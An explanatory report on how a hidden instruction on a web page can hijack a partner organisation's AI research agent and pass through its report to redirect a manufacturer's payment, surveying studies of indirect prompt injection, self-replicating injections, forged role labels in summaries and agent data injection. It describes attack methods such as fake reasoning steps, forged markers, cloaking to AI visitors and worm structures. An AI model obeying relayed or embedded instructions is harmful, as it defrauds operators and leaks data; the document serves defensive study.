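# How a hijacked partner agent can compromise a well-secured AI agent system

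## What is a compromise through a partner agent?

A compromise through a partner agent is an attack on one organisation's AI system through another organisation's AI agent. The attacker plants instructions in a web page. The partner's agent reads the page during ordinary work, follows the instructions and sends on a result that the attacker has influenced. The receiving organisation's agent accepts the result because it comes from an approved partner, and acts on it. The attacker does not need to break into the receiving organisation, and often does not need to break into the partner either.

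The attack involves an attacker, a web page, a partner agent and an internal agent. The attacker wants something done inside a target organisation but has no access to it. The attacker owns the web page or can write on it. An outside organisation runs the partner agent, which exchanges tasks or results with agents inside the target. This organisation is a designated partner, meaning that the target approved it in advance and so accepts its agent's messages. The target itself runs and governs the internal agent, whose actions the attacker wants to control. The attack needs at least one hand-off, which is security writers' term for passing a task, message or result from one agent to another.

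*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes how a compromise that starts in one organisation's agent can spread into another organisation's network by a route that the receiving organisation can neither see nor control. The framework places links between organisations' agents in the middle of three governance tiers, between systems that one organisation runs alone and the open internet.

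### Agents, tools and injected instructions

An AI agent is a language model in a software loop that plans, uses tools, observes the results and continues. Reid and colleagues define an agent by this loop, so a model that answers one question and stops is not one. The model does the planning, and the software around it turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new input. Tools are the functions that this software offers the model, such as fetching a web page, searching a database or filling in a form. They matter for security because they let a misled model change things rather than only produce bad text, and because whatever they return becomes part of what the model reads next.

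Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions that its operator never gave it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions in. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places them in content that the agent reads while doing a legitimate task. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the indirect kind requires no access to the channel between user and agent. The attacker only needs to put text where the agent will look, such as in web pages, emails, documents, database records or the responses of other software. A partner agent's report can carry injected instructions in the same way. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces the weakness to the way many applications combine the developer's instructions and third-party data in a single stretch of natural language, with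 no reliable way to keep them apart.

Indirect injection is a well-known problem. OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes it in the first entry of its 2025 list for language-model applications. In its 2026 list for agents, OWASP uses broader headings, such as goal hijack and tool misuse, and names indirect injection as a recurring path to both, as *IPI-proxy* (2026) notes.

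A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parts of a system that should not be trusted equally. A compromise through a partner agent crosses two of these boundaries, first from the web into the partner's agent and then from the partner's agent into the internal one. The target organisation can observe only the crossing into its own system. Some writers use "trust boundary" to mean the area inside the boundary. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses it this way when it judges the risk lower in systems "within a single trust boundary", where one administrator controls every agent.

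Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs. This limits the damage a misled agent can do, but doesn't protect against misuse of the permissions it still has.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents of different organisations find each other and exchange tasks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting an AI application to tools and data sources. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), from the Agentic AI Foundation, explains that an A2A agent publishes an agent card describing its identity, skills and address. Other agents can read the card and delegate work to it without a human in between. A separate walk-through from the foundation notes that A2A does not describe what a vendor's agent does inside its own process. A company that receives a report over A2A therefore cannot tell from the protocol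 which pages the partner's agent read to write it.

### A manufacturer and its market-research firm

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer runs a purchasing agent that may read supplier contracts and draft payments but has no permission to release them. The manufacturer logs every message the agent receives and every tool it uses. When the agent looks something up on the web, a filter screens the page for anything resembling an instruction before the model sees it.

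The manufacturer also buys market research from a firm it approved after the usual checks. The firm's agent scrapes suppliers' websites for prices, delivery times and company news, then sends its reports to the purchasing agent over A2A. The purchasing agent accesses the contract archive and the payment system through MCP. An attacker has placed a passage that human visitors cannot see on one supplier's page, in order to change the payee of an invoice. The invoice would still be genuine and the amount correct, but the money would go to the attacker's account.

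The attack then has five stages.

1. Page read. The research firm's agent fetches the supplier's page, hidden passage included.
2. Partner agent hijacked. The agent treats the passage as instructions and works accordingly.
3. Report sent. The manufacturer receives a report in which false payment details for the supplier sit among accurate market data.
4. Report believed. The purchasing agent acts on the payment details without checking where they came from. "Believed" means no more than that, and the usual name for it is implicit trust.
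5. Payment drafted. The purchasing agent drafts the payment to the attacker's account, using a permission it properly holds.

The attack works only if all five stages succeed, so a high success rate for a single stage in a study does not show that the whole attack is likely to work.

The attacker would not need to know much about the manufacturer. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a seller who controls only the text attached to its own product and knows nothing about the customer. In that text, the seller told a personal assistant, in general terms, to keep the product in focus and connect it with whatever the assistant knew about its user. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the share of simulated users who authorised the product rose by an average of 33.7 to 77.4 percentage points, depending on which of three test environments was used. Accepting a recommended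 product is very different from paying the wrong account, but in both cases the attacker gives a general direction and an agent with legitimate access supplies the details. For the manufacturer, those details would be the invoice and the amount.

The manufacturer is best seen as an early adopter, because such arrangements are not very common, at least in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in several industries and found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another. Their closest real counterpart to the manufacturer is Walmart, for which the company Pactum runs agents that negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers' side is still human. The protocol's sponsors report more activity. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports production use in supply chains, finance and insurance, but the 150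 organisations are supporters of the standard and may not have linked their agents to anyone else's. For *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) scanned 36.1 million internet domains for public A2A agents and collected 310 agent cards. Such a scan can miss connections that partners configure privately, so the true number of links is probably higher by some unknown amount.

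### What the manufacturer's controls leave out

Reid and colleagues list several practices that carry over from managing human staff: minimum permissions, separate people to initiate and approve a consequential action, audit trails, and due diligence on suppliers. The manufacturer is well governed in the sense that it follows all of them. It also filters what its agent reads on the web.

No control checks the content of the partner's report. The filter covers only pages that the purchasing agent fetches itself, so the hidden passage would have gone through the filter if the agent had visited the supplier's site directly. Instead, the passage arrives through the research firm, in a message from a designated partner.

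The other measures do not make up for this. The permissions allow the agent to draft payments, which is all the attacker wants it to do. The manufacturer's logs would be complete, and they would show a report received, a contract read and a payment drafted, much as on any other day. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable scenario in which a coding agent reads hidden instructions in a bug report, leaks its user's cloud credentials and deletes the project's history, while the logs show only a series of legitimate-looking tool calls.

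A rule of thumb called the Agents Rule of Two helps to locate the oversight. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* states that an agent should do at most two of the following: process untrusted inputs, access sensitive systems, and change things outside itself. The purchasing agent reads contracts and arguably changes the outside world when it drafts a payment. It also reads web pages, which remain untrusted even after filtering, so strictly it already breaks the rule. The manufacturer knows about that exposure and filters the pages, but nobody there has counted the reports as untrusted input.

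### Hijacked, malicious and impersonated partners

Neither the research firm in this case nor anyone who works for it means any harm. Its agent is "honest but vulnerable", a term from the threat model of *What Guides the Agent?* (2026). It has no aim that conflicts with its task, but it can mistake malicious content for instructions. Here, a "hijacked" agent is an honest one that has made this mistake. Several other attacks also end with a bad message from a partner, but they need different defences.

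A malicious partner is an outside organisation or agent that is itself the attacker. Unit 42 demonstrated this with a setup much like the manufacturer's, in which a malicious research assistant used an open A2A session to make a client's financial assistant buy ten shares that the user had not ordered. Such an agent can adapt its approach during a conversation, while the author of a web page has to write everything in advance. Vetting a firm's integrity might expose a dishonest partner, but it would reveal no problem with an honest firm whose agent reads a page containing malicious instructions.

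In an impersonation, the attacker runs a separate agent and passes it off as the research firm's, so the real partner is not involved. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposal for a secure agent protocol, lists this as a separate threat, identity spoofing. Cryptography deals with it fairly well, because a signed agent card lets the recipient check who published the card. Unit 42 recommends signed cards for this purpose but adds that they do not prevent the subversion of a trusted agent.

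Theft of a partner's credentials is harder to notice than impersonation. The attacker signs messages with the research firm's real keys, so every signature is valid even though the firm's agent sent nothing. The remedy is to revoke the keys once somebody discovers the theft.

An attacker can also break into a partner's systems. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider an attacker who takes over a legitimate provider's domain and replaces its agent card. They rate this as worse than a newly created malicious provider because the attacker benefits from any earlier vetting or whitelisting. Hijacking a partner agent gives the attacker the same benefit without a break-in, since the attacker only needs to get content onto a page that the agent will read.

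Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, measured how well identity checks separate these cases. They simulated a federation of organisations with AI agents and ran 14 kinds of attack on five language models, wording each attack five ways and repeating each wording three times. They added defences in layers. The first layer required a signed request, and the next required a valid, unrevoked certificate from a recognised partner. Further layers compared the agent's model, tools and standing instructions with approved versions, and applied fixed rules to what the agent could do.

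The signature requirement raised the share of attacks stopped from 20% to 100% when the attacker was an outsider without credentials. The certificate check raised it from 56% to 100% when the attacker was an impersonator with an unverifiable certificate. Nguyen and Husain call this case "stolen certificate", but they also say that their system cannot detect stolen private keys. For a compromised partner organisation, the share rose from 37% to 93% because the system refused a partner already on the revocation list, which requires that someone already knew about the compromise.

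For prompt injection, the figure was 51% with no defence and 52% with every layer switched on. The test hid its instruction in a university office's own notes, and no partner passed it along, so neither number measures how often the attack on the manufacturer would succeed. Results also varied widely between models. Two never resisted, while another resisted 93% of the time, and all were small or older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The lack of any effect from the layers is more informative than the level. Nguyen and Husain say they did not design the layers to stop injection. The layers check who is calling, whether the agent is running its approved setup and whether an action breaks a fixed rule. The research firm's report would correctly pass the checks on its sender, because it comes from the firm's real agent, running the approved model with its standing instructions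 intact.

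## How can text on a web page take over the partner's agent?

The first two stages of the attack happen entirely at the research firm. The way a language model receives its input makes the hijack possible.

At each step, the software around the model assembles one long text containing the firm's standing instructions, the current task, a record of the agent's work so far and the last tool's output, which here is the supplier's page. The software marks where each part begins, and developers train their models to give the operator's instructions priority over anything a tool returns. They call this ordering the instruction hierarchy.

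A program can avoid a similar problem with a database by sending the command and the values separately. The database will then not execute a value, whatever it contains. A language model instead receives the instructions, the markers and the page as one sequence, and produces its next output from all of it. Whether it acts on a sentence from the page or only reports it depends on tendencies learned in training, which can fail.

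The web page for Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a survey of injections published in March 2026, has a request near the top for AI agents to treat the article as educational and not to follow the commands it discusses. The request is well meant, but an agent that obeys it is following an instruction that a third party put on a web page, which is the behaviour an attacker relies on. The model can judge whether to follow such an instruction only from the content, which in an attack is written by the attacker.

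Attackers often imitate the parts of the input that the model trusts. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed about 272,000 attempts from a public competition. Inserting fake reasoning steps, which a model could mistake for its own earlier thinking, had the highest success rate. Forged markers worked comparatively well on the GPT and Claude models. One template that presented the whole situation as a simulation with a control panel succeeded on nine models and in 21 of 41 scenarios with only small changes of wording.

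Recognizing the attack doesn't always stop a model from complying, either. Six times in the tests for *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway, for example by returning the requested output along with a warning about the page.

### What a scraper passes on

A visitor to a page sees only what the browser draws after applying the page's style rules. A scraper usually reads the underlying files, so it can pick up text that never appears on the screen. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found 15,387 injections, distributed as follows.

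| Where the text sits | Why a visitor does not see it | Injections |
|---|---|---|
| Response headers, which the server sends ahead of the page | Browsers do not display them | 7,887 |
| Ordinary page elements | Style rules can move the text off-screen, shrink it, cover it or match it to the background | 4,608 |
| Structured data, intended mainly for search engines | Browsers do not display it | 1,996 |
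| Comments in the page's code | Browsers do not display them | 675 |
| Metadata, such as the text for link previews | Browsers mostly do not display it | 221 |

Of the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements, only 236 were visible when the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026. Style rules hid 2,703, and most of the rest were no longer on the pages.

The scraper determines which of these texts reach the model. About half of the injections were in response headers, so they would affect only an agent whose software passes the server's full response to the model. A scraper that reduces a page to plain text drops the headers, but it can keep hidden paragraphs because it also drops the style rules that hide them.

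Stripping a page down to plain text can make hijacking more likely. The researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, each supplied in four forms. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with the page's HTML code, 1.1% with a structured snapshot of the rendered page and 0.2% with the full server response. The researchers think markup lets the model detect that a passage was hidden, and plain text removes that clue. Part of the gap arose because the code and the full responses were too long for some models, which failed in 20% to 26% of those runs. The snapshots caused few such failures and still led to fewer hijacks than plain text, so the researchers' explanation is probably right.

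Some pages add the instruction only after they load. Unit 42 describes a page whose script decodes the text and inserts it after a delay, to get past security tools that inspect only the initial code. An agent that runs the page in a real browser would receive the text, but a simple scraper would not. The same page carried 24 injection attempts in different forms, and the attackers had labelled some of them by technique in the code.

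Attackers often hide injections, but not always. In Unit 42's data, 37.8% of injections were plain visible text, sometimes in a page footer that few people read. In the table, the 236 visible injections make up less than 2% of the total. The two teams collected pages differently, and neither share is necessarily typical of the whole web.

### Why a research agent is exposed

The research firm's agent has to read the open web, because the prices and company news that its customers pay for are on pages written by strangers, some of whom have a stake in what the report says. The firm could restrict the agent to a list of approved sites, which would keep it away from many malicious pages, but the list would have to include the supplier's own site.

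An attacker may not need to own a site to plant an injection on it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, site operators placed 78.4% of the injections, while 20.1% were in material that outsiders publish on other people's platforms, such as job postings and marketplace listings, and 1.4% were in comments and similar contributions. Shopping and job-listing sites had higher injection rates even among popular domains, and a market-research agent has good reasons to visit both.

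An attacker can also use search results to lead the agent to a new page. The security company Zscaler examined one site that was filled with keywords to make it rank highly when developers or their agents searched for a particular piece of software.

A person who checks the page may find nothing wrong, because a site can serve an injection only to visitors that look like AI agents and show everyone else a harmless version. Surveys based on ordinary web crawls would also miss such injections.

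The attack on the manufacturer also requires little of the research agent, which only has to put the wrong payment details into a report it was already going to write. It doesn't have to use a forbidden tool or leak a secret. Most injection tests count unauthorised actions, so they give only indirect evidence of how easily a page can distort a report.

### Injections found on the public web

The largest published count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches in groups or one by one to exclude tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discuss injections. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages per million. They found another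 3,312 injections through two search engines for internet-connected machines. The count is a lower bound because a phrase search misses injections in other languages or in unfamiliar wording.

Few of these texts look like an attempt to steal from a company. The largest group, with 8,469 cases, is meant to make an AI system produce garbage. About 4,100 are meant to protect personal data or copyright, and about 3,100 are meant to expose automated visitors, for instance with an instruction for any AI to include a certain word in a form. Another 1,521 promote a product, a source or a job candidate. Only 13 are meant to obtain secrets or an agent's standing instructions. Most of the texts are copies, since 54 templates cover 95% of cases.

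Google also searched Common Crawl and published its results in 2026. It looked for typical phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and then reviewed the results manually. The categories resemble those above: pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search-engine manipulation, attempts to keep agents away, and smaller numbers of attempts to steal data or delete files. Google reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no total, so the growth could be from a very small base. It judged the malicious attempts unsophisticated and saw little use of the stronger techniques already published by researchers.

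AI News (2026) reported that public pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", but Google had described only what the instructions on those pages would do if they succeeded.

Unit 42 used its parent company's web traffic data to describe 12 cases and 22 techniques. In that data, 14.2% of the injections were aimed at destroying data, while attempts to trigger harmful commands made up about 1% in the Common Crawl count. A security company's data presumably over-represents sites that somebody already found suspicious. One of Unit 42's cases was an advertisement for military glasses that contained hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack had worked against a deployed ad checker.

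Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, one of which is closer to the manufacturer's problem because it tried to make agents spend money. The attackers built a site that posed as documentation for a programming library. They wrote in its structured data that fixing an error required a three-dollar licence, and repeated the demand in a passage positioned far off-screen. Zscaler tested 26 models in a sandboxed agent that had a payment tool with no spending limit. Four of them paid: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

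The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to present the copy as the official site. When Zscaler asked the 26 models which sites were trustworthy, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. No model accepted it when given the real site for comparison. A research agent often has no real site to compare, because it visits the page to learn something its operator doesn't know.

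Zscaler's results come from a sandbox, although it calls them "measurable real-world impact". The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but these were larger than the site demanded, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier schemes.

Injections are far more common on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write and read the posts. Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report*, examined 19,802 posts from about 72 hours in late January 2026 and found that 506, or 2.6%, contained instructions aimed at other agents. One account wrote 60 of the posts, nearly all identical, and in the example text it asks only for an upvote and a follow. Keane (2026), in *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, later found 13,799 injections in a larger collection of 137,014 items, about 10%. Keane had found a higher rate in an earlier collection and attributes the difference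 to sampling and to the output of a single agent. A few prolific accounts can therefore determine the apparent rate on such a platform.

All of these are counts of planted text. Confirming that an attack succeeded would require the records of the agent that read the page, which a survey of pages doesn't include. Riegler and Gautam did not measure whether any agent obeyed, and the compliance rates from Zscaler and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* are for models that the researchers ran themselves. The surveys establish that people are putting instructions for AI systems on the web, mostly crude ones, but they don't establish how many victims there have been.

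### How often current models comply

Dziemian and colleagues report the largest test with human attackers, in which 464 participants attacked 13 models over several weeks for a prize pool of $40,000. In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary task, and the participant could write one part of what it read next, such as an email or a web page. An attack generally had to cause a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. The second condition fits the manufacturer's case well, because a report with visible traces of manipulation would be less likely to pass.

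Participants succeeded 8,648 times. Their success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. The author of a web page normally doesn't have this information.

A low success rate per attempt can still give an attacker good odds over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.5%, that chance is about 5% after 10 attempts, 39% after 100 and 92% after 500. When *p* is 8.5%, it is about 59% after 10 attempts.

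The competition partly supports this calculation, because successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts. But the formula also assumes that every target is equally vulnerable, and participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios. When vulnerability varies like this, the formula overstates the chance of breaking a particular target, and some targets may withstand almost any number of attempts.

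An attacker who can guess which model the research firm uses can also test attacks on that model in private, then plant only a text that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally broken, at least half succeeded again. A pretested attack may therefore have a chance of success closer to one in two than to one in 200, provided that the firm's agent resembles the one used in testing. It is unclear how similar the two agents have to be.

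Successful attacks can also carry over between models. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model in the competition, at rates between 44% and 81%. None of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Opus 4.5.

The models in that competition date from 2025, and newer ones do better against the same kind of attack. The organisers have repeated the event several times, most recently in August 2026 (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, less than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In the first round of such replays, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. The sets of attacks may differ between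 rounds, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

Other recent tests have had worse results. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several families of models, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average when a language model judged the outcome, and 15.4% when fixed rules did. No model openly refused in more than 1% of runs, so an operator can't rely on a refusal to warn of an attack.

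*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in documents that a model had to use to produce compliance paperwork, a task similar to writing a market report. The mean success rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% for the much older GPT-4o and between 83.8% and 89.7% for three small open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Blunt attempts to override instructions never worked on Claude Sonnet 5, and three other categories of injection each succeeded at most 5% of the time. At least one further category must have worked much more often to bring the mean up to 10.7%.

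These rates can't be combined into one because the tests differ in their attackers, tasks and definitions of success, but all show that the choice of model matters a great deal. In the manufacturer's case, the research firm chooses the model, and it may well prefer a small, cheap one for reading thousands of pages.

### Will better models end the problem?

Despite the drop to below 1%, the history of these tests gives reason to doubt that the problem will disappear as models improve. Early benchmarks such as AgentDojo used a fixed set of attack texts, and by mid-2025 those texts no longer worked on the leading models. Later that year, researchers let attackers revise their texts after each failure, and success rates against twelve published defences rose from almost zero to over 90%, as Kurakin and colleagues recount. A fixed test measures only whether a model resists existing attacks, which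 developers can train against.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the latest low scores had the same weakness. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent has two unrelated sets of tools and needs only one. In one scenario, the agent is booking a tutoring session, and the injected text must make it record somebody's vital signs in a health tracker. The attack counts as successful only if the agent calls the right tool with almost exactly the right details.

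The attacker is a group of AI agents divided into teams. Each agent proposes a text, sees the target model's response and the text's score, and revises the text. The agents can read one another's notes and the best texts so far, and they stop when one text succeeds or the budget runs out. With the strongest attackers, this method succeeded even against the most robust models tested. Every target resisted markedly less when a more capable model ran the attack. Three recent open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, resisted poorly despite high scores on ordinary benchmarks. An older, publicly available attack program called Siren had very little success even against the previous generation of models, so a developer who tested only with Siren would have concluded that the models resist attacks well.

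This result may overstate the risk. The researchers switched off the protections that Google runs outside the Gemini models, and their attacker received feedback after every try. Recording vital signs is also harmless, so a model that obeys such an instruction might still refuse one that is plainly criminal. That last objection applies less to the manufacturer, because copying a supplier's bank details into a report about that supplier looks harmless too, and nothing in the request would reveal the fraud.

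A model's general ability is also a poor guide to how well it resists injection. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between resistance and scores on a hard science test. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but the attack success rate was 8.5% for Gemini and 4.8% for Kimi. Within the Claude family, however, the more capable models resisted better. Dziemian and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how each developer trains its models. If they are right, progress depends on continued work on this particular weakness.

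Better models seem to make attacks harder. Most of the attack text that surveys find on the web follows crude templates, which would rarely work on a current leading model. Using a group of AI agents to find new attack text takes computing power and a way to test the results. That effort might be worthwhile for an attacker who hopes to redirect a manufacturer's invoice, but hardly for one after a single three-dollar licence fee. More capable models also make better attackers, so it is hard to say whether attacks will keep getting harder. Google, writing about its own office software, describes indirect injection as not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

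## How does the attack pass from the partner's agent to the internal one?

Once the hidden passage has influenced the research firm's agent, that influence can reach the manufacturer's system through the report, the conversation around it, or the agent card that the manufacturer's software read beforehand.

| Route | What crosses into the internal system | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
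| Relayed instruction | An instruction in the partner's report, copied or reworded | Roughly what the internal agent can do |
| False fact | A wrong value with no instruction attached | What the report covers and, to forge a trusted record, the data format the internal agent uses |
| Open conversation | Questions and extra requests from the partner's agent | Little for stealing information; the internal agent's tools for triggering an action |
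| Agent card | Instructions in the partner's published description | That the internal agent's model reads the card, and which tools it has |

Researchers have measured these hand-offs much less than the first hijack. *ACIArena* (2026), a benchmark for injections that cascade through groups of agents, notes that earlier security benchmarks mainly tested single agents.

### An instruction in the report

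For this route to work, the text on the supplier's page has to make the research agent add a sentence to its report, and that sentence has to make the purchasing agent change the payee of an invoice. The research agent may copy the sentence or paraphrase it. Either way, a stranger's text reaches the purchasing agent as a request from a designated partner. This change of status is known as boundary laundering.

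Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, developed a self-replicating version of this attack for connected agents. Other researchers had already shown a worm that spread between email assistants. Lee and Tiwari's text has four parts:

- a passage that makes the agent drop its original task;
- assignments for the agents, depending on their roles and tools;
- a running note in which the agents collect data as the text moves along;
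- an instruction to repeat the whole text, so that the next agent receives it too.

In tests on chains of agents, only the first agent read the poisoned email, PDF or web page. The others summarised, edited or wrote up what they received. In the data-theft version, an agent with access to customer records added the records to the note, and an agent that could write code sent them to the attacker.

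Lee and Tiwari also tested a simpler text that only told the first agent to pass an instruction to the second. When each agent saw only part of the message history, this text often failed to compromise more than two agents, while the self-replicating text spread further. The attack on the manufacturer needs only two agents, so the simpler text could be enough. Replication would matter if the purchasing agent had to pass the instruction on to another agent, such as one that releases payments.

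The models in that study, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, are long out of date, but one of its observations may still hold. GPT-4o ignored the injected text more often than GPT-3.5 did, but once compromised it made fewer copying mistakes and carried out the malicious task more reliably. Lee and Tiwari also put the sending agent's name in front of every message, but with no other defence this reduced the attack's success by only 5%.

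A more recent test comes closer to the situation of two separate organisations. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each simulated user has a personal assistant with its own private memory, and the assistants cannot contact one another. The users exchange ordinary documents, which they ask their assistants to read and write. The researchers planted an attack text in one document. To spread, the text had to enter an assistant's memory, reappear in an unrelated document that the assistant wrote later, and enter the memory of the next assistant to read that document.

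The attack reached a first assistant in 78% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. It reached a second in 57% of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, 67% with Kimi K2.6, 92% with GPT-OSS-120B and 93% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An assistant counted as infected if its memory contained the attacker's goal, whether or not the assistant acted on it. The goals ranged from preferring a brand of cola to repeatedly running the attacker's software.

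Each run gave the attack several chances to spread, so a single document is less dangerous than these figures suggest. Infected assistants reproduced the goal in 69% of the documents they wrote, but the rate was only about half that with GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.6 Luna assistants that read an infected document adopted the goal 69% of the time. Multiplying Luna's two rates gives roughly a one in four chance that a given document passes on the goal. If the infection persisted at a research firm that sends a report every week, it would have many such chances to spread.

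Some features of the test favoured the attacker. The attack text degraded at every hop because assistants shortened it, paraphrased it or left parts out. In the main experiments, the researchers therefore had infected assistants send each new document to the attacker's server, which inserted a fresh copy. A research firm could block this by restricting where its agent may send data. All assistants in a run also used the same model, and the researchers had tuned the text to it. The tuning took 4,002 test jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. For Grok 4.6, they stopped after 571 because of the cost, when the text was reaching a second assistant in about 20% of runs. The manufacturer and its research firm may well use different models, in which case the attacker would need one text that works on both.

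Self-replicating injections can also arise in training. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a September 2026 report in which OpenAI said that adversarial training of its models had produced injections that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools.

Agents sometimes fail or refuse to pass an instruction on. In one case in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a person who did not own an agent tried to make it broadcast an injection to other agents on a simulated social platform. He tried encoded text, instructions inside an image and fake configuration settings, but the agent complied with none of them. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, 2026) describes a group chat of agents based on a small Llama model. One agent leaked a secret, but the other two did not repeat it.

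Neither result is very reassuring for the manufacturer. The broadcast was an obviously suspicious request from a stranger, unlike a line of payment details in a routine report. In the group chat, nobody had designed the secret to spread.

### What summarising does to an injection

A market-research agent usually condenses many pages into a few paragraphs, which can destroy an injection. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a self-spreading attack that lost some of its meaning whenever a model rewrote it, which limited how far it could spread on its own. Lee and Tiwari likewise list incomplete copies among the reasons their attacks failed.

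Rewording seems to damage a long instruction with exact steps more than a short claim. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 98% of the DeepSeek V4 Pro assistants had the attacker's goal in memory by the end, but only 71% also retained enough of the instructions to spread it. The others had often reworded the instructions. A bank account number is short, and a careful summariser would try to reproduce it exactly.

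Summarising can also remove the signs that a text came from a web page. The false payment details from the hidden paragraph on the supplier's page appear in the report as a line in the research firm's usual style. Unless the firm attaches a source to each statement, the purchasing agent can't tell that this line came from a hidden paragraph and the next one from a published price list.

Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, measured a more extreme case in coding agents. When an agent runs out of room for its conversation, its software has a model summarise everything and then discards the original. Five of the nine tools tested first turn the conversation into one long text, with plain-text labels to show who wrote each part. These tools do not neutralise identical labels inside a web page or file. An attacker can therefore write a fake label on a web page, followed by an approval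 the user never gave.

Dabirsiaghi planted the same fake approval in all nine tools and ran each summariser 15 times. In the five tools that rely on plain-text labels, 87% to 100% of the summaries recorded the approval as the user's own. In the four tools that store the author of each message separately from its text, none of the summaries did. Those summaries often still included the fake approval, but attributed it to a document.

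The attack rarely worked without the forged label. In one of the vulnerable tools, 87% of summaries attributed the text to the user when it carried the label, compared with 6% when the same text did not. Summarising alone therefore doesn't usually cause a web page's text to be mistaken for a user's instruction. Once a summary contained the false attribution, summarising it four more times did not remove it.

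An agent that starts from such a summary has no reason to doubt it. Dabirsiaghi planted an instruction not to touch a certain folder, then set a task that required editing a file in it. Agents planned to avoid the file in 92% of cases when the instruction was planted, 98% when the user had given it and 6% when there was no such instruction. Agents were more cautious about running an attacker's command, which they ran in five out of five trials when the summary covered a short conversation and two out of five when it covered a very long one. A genuine approval from the user had exactly the same effect as the forged one.

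Dabirsiaghi, who works for the security company Pixee, studied an agent's own memory. In a hand-off between companies, the attacker only needs the manufacturer's agent to mistake the text for the research firm's words, rather than for those of its own user.

### A false fact in the report

The attacker can also leave out the instruction. Suppose the hidden paragraph only gives a new bank account number for the supplier. The research agent reports this as company news, and the purchasing agent uses the number when it next drafts a payment to the supplier. The research agent accurately reports what the page contains, so it hasn't been hijacked. A filter that looks for instructions would find none on the page or in the report.

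A bare fact helps the attacker only if it fits what the agents are already doing. The research agent might leave out bank details as irrelevant, or the purchasing agent might take the account number from the contract archive instead. A false price or rumour of insolvency would fit more easily into a market report, but it wouldn't redirect a payment.

The attacker can make a false fact more persuasive by disguising it as data from a more reliable source. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, call this agent data injection. They define it by what the model mistakes the attacker's text for. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the data that the agent's own software vouches for, such as the sender of an email, and *U* the data that outsiders can write, such as the email's body. The attacker adds a text *A* to *U*. In an ordinary instruction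 injection, the model *M* responds almost as if *A* were one of its instructions:

*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

In agent data injection, it responds almost as if *A* were trusted data:

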